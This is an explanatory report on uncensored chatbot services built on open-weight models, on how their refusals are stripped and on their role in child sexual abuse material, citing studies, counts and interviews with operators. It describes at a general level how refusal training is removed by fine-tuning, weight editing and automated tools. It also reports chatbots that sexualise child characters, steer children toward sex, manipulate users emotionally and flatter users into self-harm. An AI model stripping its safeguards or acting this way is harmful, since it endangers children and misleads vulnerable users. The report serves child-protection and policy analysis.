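# Uncensored chatbot services built on open-weight models, and child sexual abuse material

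## What are uncensored chatbot services, and what is child sexual abuse material?

An uncensored chatbot service is a website or app where people talk with a chatbot that rarely declines a request. Many offer romantic or sexual role-play with invented characters, and most of the sexual content involves adults. Some also carry writing and pictures that sexualise children. Such pictures and videos are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the term that police and child-protection bodies now prefer to "child pornography".

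A chatbot that has lost its refusals will write a sexual scene between adults, and it may also write one about a child unless somebody adds another safeguard. Who could add one depends on how the chatbot works and whose computers it runs on.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The text that goes into the model is called the prompt. The model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. On a role-play site, the prompt usually includes a written description of the character and the earlier conversation as well as the user's latest message, so that the reply continues in the character's voice.

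*AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, explains that a chatbot generates its output statistically and that even its developer does not know in advance how it will answer. A company therefore cannot approve its chatbot's replies beforehand, the way a publisher approves a book. It has to shape the model's general behaviour or check each exchange as it happens. It also cannot assume that the model's training data was harmless, since studies cited by JCOTS found large quantities of abusive and sexually explicit content in popular training datasets.

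### Safeguards in the model and around it

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), large numbers of workers at the large AI companies instruct models when and how to refuse. Some harmful requests still get through, especially when users phrase them cleverly, while other users complain that the chatbot refused something innocent.

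A safety filter is separate software that checks what users write or what the model returns, and blocks some of it. Most filters rely on a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways to build a classifier. Traditionally, developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns from these without being given the written rule. In the newer method, a reasoning model is given both the rule and the content, and determines whether the rule applies. This makes the rule easy to revise, but it is slow and expensive, so OpenAI often uses a small, fast classifier to select the content that the reasoning model checks. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power, an expense that a small operator has an obvious motive to avoid.

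An uncensored model is one that rarely refuses requests, either because someone removed its refusal training or because it never had any. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) defines uncensoring as the removal of refusal behaviour from the model itself, as distinct from external filters or classifiers. The term therefore applies only to refusal training, which is copied along with the model, and not to filters, which stay on the servers where their owner installed them.

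How well a service is protected depends on both the model's refusals and any filters around it, so a service that runs an uncensored model can still have safeguards. An operator could run a model that writes freely about sex between adults and put a filter in front of it that blocks anything sexual about children. If a site relied on the model's refusals alone, nothing would detect it when a user got around them.

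### Closed and open-weight models

The maker of a closed model keeps it on its own computers, and other people use it through the maker's website or through a programming connection that lets them build it into their own apps. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) anyone can download, run and alter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from fully private models to fully open ones, whose training data and code are also public. Child-protection bodies often write "open-source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. The ability to download the weights is usually what matters for abuse, whether or not the data and code are public too.

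How a company releases a model determines what it can do about problems found later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated one of its closed models, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. At release, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

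| Safeguard | Closed model, reached through its maker's service | Open-weight model, run by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The maker sets it and can change it for every user | The maker sets the original version; anyone with the weights can remove it |
| Safety filters | The maker runs them on its own servers | Whoever runs the model decides whether to have any |
| Watching for misuse | The maker can monitor use and close accounts | The maker sees nothing; the operator may |
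| Correction and withdrawal | The maker can patch the model, restore an old version or end the service | The maker can stop distributing the model, but existing copies keep working |

The right-hand column means an absence of control only when a person runs a model at home, where neither the maker nor anyone else can see the conversation. The operator of a commercial chatbot service probably got its model from a model host, a platform for downloading models. It then runs the model on its own servers or pays an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for other companies' apps. Either way, every message passes through a machine that some business controls, and that business could install a filter. The app looks the same to the customer whichever kind of model it uses.

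A closed model does not guarantee safety either. WYSU notes that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to generate deepfake child sexual abuse material. However, the maker of a closed model can still notice such a failure and fix it for all users at once.

Open weights also have benefits, which is why few people propose banning them outright. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptation to minority languages, independent safety testing, and the freedom to process sensitive data without sending it to someone else's server. Some people also defend models without refusals. A security executive told WYSU that they help with catching criminals and with cybersecurity research, and the developer of one tool for removing refusals objected that a very small group of companies otherwise decides what is acceptable. These are reasonable arguments for letting adults use such models, but they don't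 justify a business running one without a filter against child abuse content.

### Companion services and characters

A companion service is a website or app where users have ongoing conversations, often romantic or sexual, with chatbot characters. Each character is a persona defined by a description that the service or a user writes. Participants in the study *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) named fourteen platforms they used for such relationships. Five were general-purpose chatbots, six were companion platforms and three were built for role-play. Ten offered lasting characters that users could customise and share.

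People also seek companionship from chatbots not sold for that purpose, and JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain little by treating "AI companions" as a separate class, since the underlying technology is the same. This seems right for emotional dependence, the study's main concern, but the distinction is still somewhat useful for sexual content about children. A service that lets users publish characters, often with portraits, hosts other people's material as well as providing conversation, so its public catalogue can contain abusive material before anyone starts a chat.

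### What counts as child sexual abuse material

In this field, a child is any person under 18. In *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, Greijer and Doek (2025) recommend the term "child sexual abuse material" for material that depicts acts of sexual abuse or focuses on a child's genitals. They use a wider term, "child sexual exploitation material", for other sexualised depictions, though many organisations use the two interchangeably. The guidelines have some authority because they come from a working group that included Interpol, Europol and UNICEF.

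The objection to the term "child pornography" is that "pornography" suggests consent, which a child cannot give. ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, says in its *Overview of Terms and Recommendations* (2025) that "pornography" is primarily used for adults taking part in consensual acts, in material that is often legal. ECPAT also argues that terms like "child pornography" shift blame onto children. Greijer and Doek add that as pornography becomes more normal, the word may make the abuse seem trivial or even legitimate. The older phrase still appears in judgments and charges because treaties and national statutes use it.

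AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly by a generative model. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) counts both wholly and partially synthetic material, and links it to new abuse of known survivors as well as to images of children who had not been abused before. ECPAT describes artificially created material as involving no contact abuse of real children in its production. An image can fit that description and still show a real child's face, or come from a model trained on photographs of real abuse. People who defend synthetic material sometimes move from the claim that no child was touched to make an image to the separate claim that no real child is in it.

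Text-only material is written sexual content about children with no image. Some organisations count it as CSAM. Greijer and Doek note that many prefer the word "material" to "images" so as to include written story lines and audio. In this report, CSAM means images and video unless text is specified, because the law often treats the two differently. The Council of Europe's main treaties on the subject cover only what "visually depicts" a child, while the definition in the United Nations cybercrime convention of 2024 "may include written or audio content".

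Hash matching finds copies of known abuse images by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list of those images' fingerprints. It can't detect newly generated images, which aren't on the list, or conversations, which have no fingerprints, so a service that wants to catch either needs a classifier. American companies that find apparent CSAM report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs.

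### Four problems under one name

Headlines about "sexual chatbots and children" may refer to any of four things, which call for different remedies.

One is sexual content between an adult user and a character whom both the description and the story present as an adult. Pornography is lawful in most of Europe and in North America, though Greijer and Doek point out that most other parts of the world prohibit it. It is hard to say how much companion use is sexual. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on the forum site Reddit, found that sexual role-play was the focus of less than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots. But some of those communities ban explicit posts, and people may not discuss their private use in public, so the figure is weak evidence about the conversations themselves. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman and Andreou, 2026), a study of a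 popular platform for user-made characters, found that some users complained about too much sexual content and others about too little.

Text role-play that sexualises a child character is a different matter, even when the user is an adult and no picture appears. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, have identified companion chatbots modelled as children that encourage users to act out abuse. The charity describes them in *Harm without limits* (2026) and is concerned that they make such behaviour seem normal and give offenders an outlet.

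The Internet Watch Foundation found AI-generated CSAM on a chatbot site in 2025, some of it in the gallery where users choose a character and some behind the chat window. Its analysts could not test whether the chatbots had produced the images, because that is outside the charity's legal remit. A site can show abuse images without generating them. It can also generate an image that appears only in one private chat, so an inspector who looks only at the public pages would miss it.

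The remaining problem is that children use chatbots themselves. A 2025 Pew survey cited by JCOTS found that 64% of American teenagers do. Some companion chatbots steer conversations towards sex unprompted, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, and when the user is a child, the exchange can come to resemble grooming. The chatbot may well be playing an adult character. Of the fourteen platforms in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, only five had an "underage mode" that lets a guardian restrict adult content with a password.

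A single service can have all four. For example, an app might run an uncensored open-weight model, let users write and publish characters, and draw pictures of them on request, with no filters and a tick-box age check. One customer, aged 40, has a romance with a character who is a 35-year-old architect, which is legal in many countries. Another customer publishes a character described as a child, and other users turn the chats sexual. Someone asks the app for a picture of that character, and the result is CSAM. A 14-year-old ticks the box, starts talking to the architect, and receives the same sexual replies as the 40-year-old.

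A proper age check would help the 14-year-old but do nothing about the child character, whose users may all be adults. A filter for sexual text about children would catch that character's chats but miss the architect's replies to the 14-year-old, which need not mention a child. Hash matching would catch none of these cases, because it detects known images and the only abuse picture is new. The cases can also overlap. If the 14-year-old creates a character of the same age and the chat turns sexual, one conversation involves both a child user and a sexualised child character.

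## How is a chatbot service built on a model without safety filters?

A business could run an uncensored chatbot service without training its own language model. It could use a model that a large developer trained and released, a hobbyist altered to stop refusing requests, and someone else compressed and uploaded again. The business would then add a website, characters and a way to pay. Most of the people in this chain never see what users and chatbots write to each other, and those who do are usually the ones selling the service.

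### From developer to user

The developer pays for the original training, which is the expensive part, and usually adds refusal training and a licence. After release, it cannot see how the model is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it cannot even trace a case of misuse to its source. This admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops large models itself. A corrected version helps only if people install it, and people who removed the refusals on purpose will not do so.

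The modifier then removes the model's refusals and publishes the result. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that did this between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest model host. Of these accounts, 61% published only one uncensored model. Modifiers know what they changed and can see how often people download the model, but they learn little about what happens afterwards.

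A mostly different group of people then compresses these models, storing each of a model's numbers less precisely so that the file is smaller and the model runs on a cheaper computer. Only 24% of the modifiers that 10a Labs identified also compressed models, and three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The copies make a model hard to withdraw. One of those three accounts and the 936 copies it had published disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other people's copies stayed in circulation. Models also spread between hosts. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models and their criminal uses, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a third of the models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms.

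The model host sees every upload and can restrict or disable access to it, but it cannot see what people do with a file after downloading it. Much of what the host knows about the file comes from the uploader. Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, lists the parent model, licence and training data as details that the uploader can fill in. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licensing, found that only 7.1% of models on the platform declare their training data.

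If the service uses an inference provider, that provider handles the conversations and could filter them or cut off the service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured commercial access to open-weight models in late 2025 and found that providers running the same model differed materially in speed, in how much text the model would accept and in how they handled errors. Their safety filters presumably vary too.

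Mainstream providers seem to offer few uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found one among 529 in a large marketplace that gives access to many providers. But some businesses specialise in uncensored models. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned one from a prolific modifier and sells access to several, including one for role-play. Hobbyists then made 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model, so models pass from businesses to hobbyists as well as from hobbyists to businesses.

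The companion service chooses the model, writes the standing instructions included in every prompt, stores the characters and collects payment. If it runs the model on its own servers, it may be the only business able to read the chats. It can delete a character, block a reply or close an account. Users supply their own messages and any characters they create. They can report a public character that sexualises a child, but they cannot see other users' private chats.

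Casper and colleagues argue that supply chains of this kind make accountability harder to determine, because many people, often in different countries, alter a model and pass it on. This is true of the people early in the chain. If a model with six ancestors has a harmful trait, it may be impossible to tell who introduced it. A commercial service has less of an excuse, because it can check what its model writes without knowing the model's ancestry.

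### Why refusals do not survive modification

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in a long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text. Developers generally train them to refuse certain requests later, with far less training. This leaves the underlying abilities in place, so a model that refuses to write a scene is often still able to write it. Any further training adjusts the same parameters that produce the refusals.

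This is why *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), summarising a series of experiments, calls such safety behaviour "shallow and cheaply reversible when weights are available". Tse and colleagues note that harmless training data can also erode refusals. An operator who trained a model on romantic dialogue between adults to improve its style might unintentionally weaken its refusals about children, and might not notice unless someone tested the model afterwards.

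Developers can also remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without further training, because researchers have found that refusals depend on a narrow and identifiable part of the model's internal activity. According to Sokhansanj, removing refusals did little damage to models' general abilities in earlier experiments. Companion services would have had a reason to avoid the edited models if they had been noticeably worse at conversation.

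Some models were never trained to refuse requests. These include base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training and which developers often release for others to build on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safety filters published alongside a model as trivial to disable.

Lin and colleagues tested how refusals pass from one model to the next. They put 55 harmful questions to twelve models made by each of four methods, and to the parent models. One of the methods, merging, combines the weights of two or more models into a new one.

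| How someone made the model | Harmful questions answered by the parent models | Harmful questions answered by the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct editing | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

After training or editing, models that had mostly refused requests mostly answered them. Merging and compression changed little because the parent models already lacked refusals. With only twelve models in each row, the small differences in the last two rows are probably due to chance.

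The test was fairly crude because Lin and colleagues counted a question as answered if the reply contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so a useless or evasive reply could count. Two language models also scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged above 4 while the others averaged below 2. On the questions about child abuse, uncensored models answered 66% and the others 21%. There were only five such questions, and a direct question differs from a long role-play. Still, the result suggests that "uncensored" is a matter of degree, since these models declined about a third of the time, though that is far too seldom for a service to rely on as a safeguard.

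### How many uncensored models are there?

Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024. Lin and colleagues estimated that each would take at least ten minutes to install, or more than thirteen years in total. They decided instead to infer which models were uncensored from how they were related.

Researchers gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms that people use to advertise a lack of restrictions, and 1,309 datasets associated with them. They arranged these in a network in which each model or dataset is a point and an arrow runs from each parent to whatever someone made from it. They then labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as having had safety training, and 171 datasets as one or the other. A neural network learned from these examples to label the remaining points, using each point's own description and those of its neighbours. For example, if a model's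 page gives no hint of its behaviour, but its parent lacks refusals and its training data is full of harmful answers, the method would probably label it uncensored. In all, it labelled 11,598 models as uncensored.

The method correctly classified about 99% of the seed models held back for testing, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. The uncensored seeds came from a directory of uncensored models or were tagged as uncensored, and the others came from established organisations that described their safety training. The method is probably less accurate on unlabelled models, which would include many less obvious cases.

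Lin and colleagues also report that all 84 of the supposedly uncensored models they ran were in fact uncensored. The 84 consisted of twelve models drawn for each method plus some of the parents, so they were not a simple random sample. Most models on the list are compressed copies, and finding that all twelve sampled copies were correctly labeled does not, on its own, rule out an error rate of up to about 22% among such copies (at the 95% confidence level).

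The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month in March 2025. About 30% of the models (3,446 of 11,598) were suited to sexual role-play, judging by keywords in the uploaders' descriptions. The study did not check how the models perform.

Their claim that Hugging Face had identified and flagged only 16.52% of the models as violating its content policy also needs correcting. The flag is a notice that a model is "not for all audiences". Hugging Face describes it as a tag that uploaders can add to their own pages, and its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, says the tag is meant to spare visitors violent or sexual content they had not asked for. The 16.52% is therefore the share of models with a warning label, and is very weak evidence of how many the platform had examined or found in breach of its rules.

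Of the 11,598 models on the list, 8,647, or about three quarters, are compressed copies of others on the list, which leaves 2,951. Some of these are general base models that nobody modified to remove refusals, including the most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads. Based on the averages that Lin and colleagues report, the ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads on the list, and most of those ten are also general-purpose models. This suggests that a few thousand distinct models had weak or missing refusals by mid-2025, and that a smaller number had been deliberately modified to remove them.

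Sokhansanj searched for uncensored models by keyword and counted 8,608 repositories (pages holding a model's files) up to September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", so the search would catch some models that still refuse requests, and it would miss uncensored models with discreet names. The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular general-purpose model. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times, while a service with a million customers may need to download it only once.

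Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues found similar results with different questions and a different scoring method, so the general finding that modified models comply more often is fairly secure. Sokhansanj's prompts covered topics such as fraud, prejudice and disinformation, so the results are only indirect evidence about sexual role-play.

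The two most recent studies seem to disagree about the importance of compressed copies. 10a Labs regards them as the step that makes a model usable, while Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj treated any repository without an explicit label as uncompressed. The largest account in the data, which 10a Labs identifies as a redistributor of compressed copies, alone had 21.5% of all downloads. Compression probably matters most to people running a model at home, since a company can rent a bigger computer.

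In the newest count, which runs to March 2026 and separates originals from copies, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models. Modifiers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025. Then someone released a program that automated the work, and the average rose to about 338. On those figures, more than two fifths of all the originals appeared in the last four and a half months. A language model did the sorting and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so the total may be quite inaccurate.

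The operator of a companion service needs only one suitable model, so the exact number available is not very important. 10a Labs found that new applications built on uncensored models began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the automated program appeared and at about the time such models became easier to install. Easier installation seems to have increased the use of these models more than the creation of additional ones did.

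### Which services use them?

Lin and colleagues also tried to start from the models and find the services built on them. They searched five general directories of AI apps for services that advertised a lack of restrictions, and included every service listed in two directories of sexual chatbots. They then narrowed the list in several steps.

| Step | Services | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
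| Candidates found in the directories | 853 | |
| Judged likely to offer uncensored text chat | 188 | 22% |
| At least one underlying model identified | 65 | 35% |
| An uncensored open-weight model among them | 52 | 80% |
| Sexual role-play offered | 37 | 71% |
| Character prompts usable for role-play of child sexual abuse | 29 | 78% |

The last row counts 29 of the 37 services that remained after four rounds of selection, but it is the one people are likely to quote, as "78% of uncensored role-play apps". Lin and colleagues say only that the prompts "could be used" for such abuse. They give no criteria for this, and the phrase might cover anything from a character openly described as a child to one that a user could easily reinterpret. They did not report how often anyone used the characters that way, or what the chatbots replied.

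The middle rows have a different problem: the researchers couldn't identify the model behind 123 of the 188 services. They read each service's settings page, looked through its users' discussions and watched the data passing between the site and their browser. The true share of the 188 using an uncensored open-weight model could be anywhere from 28%, if none of those 123 did, to 93%, if all of them did. The table's 80% is based on the other 65, and there's no particular reason to think that services that reveal their models resemble those that hide them.

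Finding an uncensored model on a site does not prove that a given character runs on it. Of the 52 services, 41 offered more than one model, and 37 included a closed model or one whose refusals had not been removed. The study did not establish whether the services ran their own safety filters.

The sample shows that dozens of web services ran on uncensored open-weight models in 2025. Most of them charged money, and sexual role-play was their most common use. The 52 services relied on only 98 uncensored models, fewer than 1% of those on the researchers' list, and 18 of the services used the same one. Eleven of the 37 role-play services hid sexual characters until a visitor turned on a setting, so a program that reads only the public pages would miss them.

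Sexual role-play is less common among programs whose code is public. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications using uncensored models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and only 11 were for sexual role-play. 10a Labs later found 1,643, of which 92 (under 6%) were for sexual role-play or storytelling, mostly small projects that had attracted little interest. Part of the gap must come from where the researchers looked, since two of the seven directories listed only sexual chatbots. Commercial services also have little reason to publish their code. Neither source can show what proportion of all companion services use uncensored models, and no study covered here has measured it.

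### Licences that services ignore

A licence is the only form of control that nominally follows an open-weight model wherever it goes. Lin and colleagues compared the licences of the 98 uncensored models with how the services used those models. Twenty-five of the models barred commercial use, and 25 of the 52 services were using at least one of these commercially (the matching numbers are a coincidence). Some of those services may have had private permission, which the researchers could not have seen.

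Licence breaches like this are common throughout the field. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into the software that uses them, and found that the software's makers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones 35.5% of the time. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences and found the full licence text with only 4.2% of them. A companion service that ignores a licence is therefore behaving much like many other software businesses, and the breach is not a sign that it tolerates abuse.

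The owner of a model could in principle use its licence to stop a service that breaks its terms, but would first have to find out that the service was using the model. One role-play service in the study had renamed two open-weight models in its menu, and the researchers identified them only by reading its users' discussions. The owner may also be a hobbyist who made the model for sexual role-play and can't afford a lawsuit. An operator can also avoid the problem by picking another model, since 44 of the uncensored models in use had licences that didn't restrict commercial use. *Don't Trust the Label* advises owners who need their terms obeyed to rely on contracts, or to approve each person before they can download the model.

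## Who runs these services, who uses them, and why?

Companion services range from companies with millions of customers to one person with a laptop. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) found 103 dedicated services through web searches, 49 of them mainly romantic or sexual. About half of the companies were based in the United States. In January 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom began investigating one of the larger services over its age checks. That service had nearly 6.5 million users a month, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The smallest described below had about 400. Most of these figures cover companion services in general, because nobody has counted the customers of those that run on uncensored models.

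### How the business began

The paid trade in uncensored role-play dates from 2023. Weiss and Sternlicht (2024), in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, interviewed 18 developers and founders for the business magazine Fortune. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, small companies got around the safeguards on its models to build erotic chatbots. OpenAI could ban the companies, and one executive compared the contest to Whac-a-Mole.

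In February 2023 Meta gave a language model to selected researchers, and someone leaked it within weeks. Developers could then alter a capable model and run it without Meta's involvement. That summer Meta released a better version under a licence that allowed commercial use.

One founder had opened a catalogue of user-written characters that March because a larger platform, Character.AI, did not allow racier chats. It made little money until July, when he added a chat service built on Meta's new model, with prices starting at $5 a month. By January 2024 he said it was earning at a rate of more than $1 million a year. He did not moderate users' text, and the most popular scenarios on the site sexualised children. Some competitors could use the same models but chose to screen for scenarios involving minors.

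### Four small operators in 2026

*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) draws on a reporter's conversations with four people who had built chatbot platforms. The user numbers and earnings come from the developers themselves.

A developer in Paris built his platform in three weeks and launched it in March 2026. When he spoke to the Bureau, it had nearly 400 users and brought in about $100 a month. Users get ten free messages a day and can subscribe for $12.49 or $24.99 a month, so he probably had four to eight subscribers. Users can design a character for free, but they don't find out that they have to pay to create it until they click to do so. Those who stay away for several days get an automated email that refers to their last conversation.

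A developer in Canada offers unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies and extra personas. A married couple in Romania run a role-play app and read the flagged content themselves. The husband said that people who only want money "drop all guardrails", but also that stronger age checks would drive users away. They raised the app's declared minimum age from 13 to 16, and later required every new character to be presented as at least 16. Such a rule would be inadequate on any service that allows sexual role-play, because a 16-year-old is still a child.

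The fourth developer, in London, ran his platform alone until he sold it to an undisclosed buyer. He got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and says the platform now has 100,000. The average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

His platform also let users connect their own models, including open-weight ones without safeguards that would "pretty much say anything". The user then picks the model, while the platform supplies the characters and the place to chat. The developer could still read conversations. He told the Bureau that most were romantic or sexual role-play and that some of what he read was "quite disturbing". He also said the users were fairly young, though he collected no data on age. A platform that can read its users' chats could also filter them, even if it did not supply the model.

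The Paris developer reads his users' chats too, although his site tells them that conversations are encrypted and private. About a third of the photos they upload are tagged "intimate". His moderation tool had flagged one conversation as possible child sexual abuse material, but the Bureau did not verify this. Larger services also reserve access to what users write. Of 16 popular companion services whose policies Qian and colleagues read, 14 claimed broad rights over users' content.

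Popular companion apps, like small operators, try to keep their users from leaving. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 users' goodbyes across the six most downloaded companion apps. In 37.4% of cases the chatbot answered with some form of emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt.

### Where users went when large platforms became stricter

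Character.AI, which has millions of users, stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025, after several lawsuits alleged serious harm. The Bureau found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and developers eager to provide them. The Paris developer keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he can promote his site. The Canadian said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it", and said his core users were aged 16 to 25. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed only ask users to tick a box to confirm their age.

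In 2023, the founder whom Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed had similarly advertised his service to people banned by OpenAI, who wanted content that a large company would not produce. Character.AI turned teenagers away in 2025 because of their age, whatever they wanted to talk about. According to Qian and colleagues, half of Character.AI's ten most popular characters came from anime and games. A teenager who only wanted to continue an adventure story might therefore end up on a site used mostly for sexual role-play.

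It is unclear how many people moved. The evidence consists of forum threads and the accounts of developers, who have an interest in sounding successful. The Bureau gives no traffic figures from before and after the change, and the web data that Qian and colleagues used ends in March 2025, which is too early to show its effect. Even 100,000 users is a small number compared with Character.AI's millions, though there are dozens of these platforms and the developer did not say how many of his users came from Character.AI. Some teenagers may have switched to a general chatbot or given up role-play. The evidence shows that displacement happens, but not whether most of the excluded teenagers ended up somewhere worse.

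In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to let adults opt in to erotic content. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the magazine that OpenAI had seen strong demand and might win users from specialised services. If adults can get lawful erotica from a mainstream chatbot, uncensored services could be left with a larger share of customers who are under age or who want content that every large company prohibits. This shift is speculative, but it would make the remaining services riskier even as they shrank.

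### How big is the market?

The most quoted figure for companion platforms is 46 to 91 million visits a month from the UK. The Bureau links it to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but it comes from Qian and colleagues at four British universities. Most of these are estimated visits to ChatGPT and six other general chatbots by people using them for company. The second and third rows below are derived from their statement that romantic and sexual sites receive 44% of UK visits to dedicated companion services.

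| Type of use | UK visits a month, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Romantic and sexual companion sites | 5.2 million |
| Other dedicated companion sites | about 6.6 million |
| General chatbots used for company | about 34 to 79 million |
| Total | 46 to 91 million |

The estimate for general chatbots is very uncertain. Qian and colleagues estimate that 3.4% to 39.8% of use resembles companionship, based on one study by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. Their total for visits seems to use a minimum of 17.3%, from their appendix, instead of 3.4%. Using 3.4% would reduce the lower end of the total from 46 million to under 20 million.

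The 5.2 million visits are more relevant to uncensored role-play, although they include sites with ordinary safeguards and leave out most mobile app use. Worldwide, romantic and sexual sites had about 29 million visitors a month. Much of this audience is probably casual, since visitors came back only about three times a month on average, compared with 16 times for services that mix romance with other kinds of companionship.

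Estimates of revenue are weaker still. According to the Bureau, the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that the UK's companion sector earned about £1.3 billion (around $1.7 billion) in 2024 and would grow by 32% a year for four years. The figures in Qian and colleagues imply a world market of between about $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion a year, so the UK would account for more than half of it. This is hard to believe when fewer than 2% of the companies they located were British, and the two estimates presumably count different things. Qian and colleagues also found revenue data for only 4.2% of romantic and sexual companion companies, and assumed that each of the others earned $145,000, about a seventh of what the founder in Fortune's report said his site was making.

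### Who uses chatbots, and for what?

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported in November that children in the UK are more likely than adults to use chatbots. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, along with their parents, in August and September. Of the surveyed children who go online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Among those users, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% (about 7% of all the children online) for company or someone to talk to.

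A Bengali-language news report by bdnews24.com (2026) gives further results. Just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had tried role-play with a chatbot, but the question also covered asking a chatbot to behave like a human and make decisions, so much of this role-play may have been neither romantic nor sexual. Of 2,081 adults, 64% had recently used a chatbot. The report also gives a figure of 12% for talking with AI characters, but doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all the adults or only of those who use chatbots.

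Younger children use chatbots too, even though the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of US children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

Surveys that ask about "AI companions" can produce much higher numbers. Muldoon and Mullally (2025), in *Me, myself and AI*, surveyed people aged 18 to 24 in the UK for the Autonomy Institute. The Bureau reports that four in five had used an AI companion and 17% had felt dependent on one. Dedicated companion services probably don't have that many users, and the survey may well have counted general chatbots.

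Qian and colleagues estimate that 68% of users on romantic and sexual sites are men. People aged 18 to 24 make up nearly 39% of users on these sites and the mixed services. The researchers suspect that many in this age group are really under 18, because Ofcom found that a third of children give a false adult age on social media. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it on companion sites.

### The case for models that do not refuse

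People who make and use uncensored models defend them on several grounds, most of which are reasonable where adults are concerned. Sexual fiction about adults is lawful in many countries, and mainstream chatbots have often declined to write it. A disabled 56-year-old man with post-traumatic stress disorder told Weiss and Sternlicht that he talked to an erotic chatbot for three to six hours a day and slept better afterwards. Weiss and Sternlicht describe the evidence for such benefits as scant, but adults don't usually have to show that a story is good for them before they are allowed to read it.

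The founder in their report extended this defence to role-play about children. He compared his site to a long-established archive of fan fiction, and argued that it is better for people to consume such material if no real child is involved. The second argument depends on evidence about what the material leads people to do. The comparison with fiction is partly fair, since novels and memoirs do describe child abuse, and a filter that blocked every mention of it would stop survivors from writing about their own lives. But an archive stores stories that people have written, while his service produces new sexual scenes to each customer's wishes and charges for them. Protecting the freedom of novelists and survivors to write does not require allowing that service. The defence is even weaker for pictures, because they can show a real child's face.

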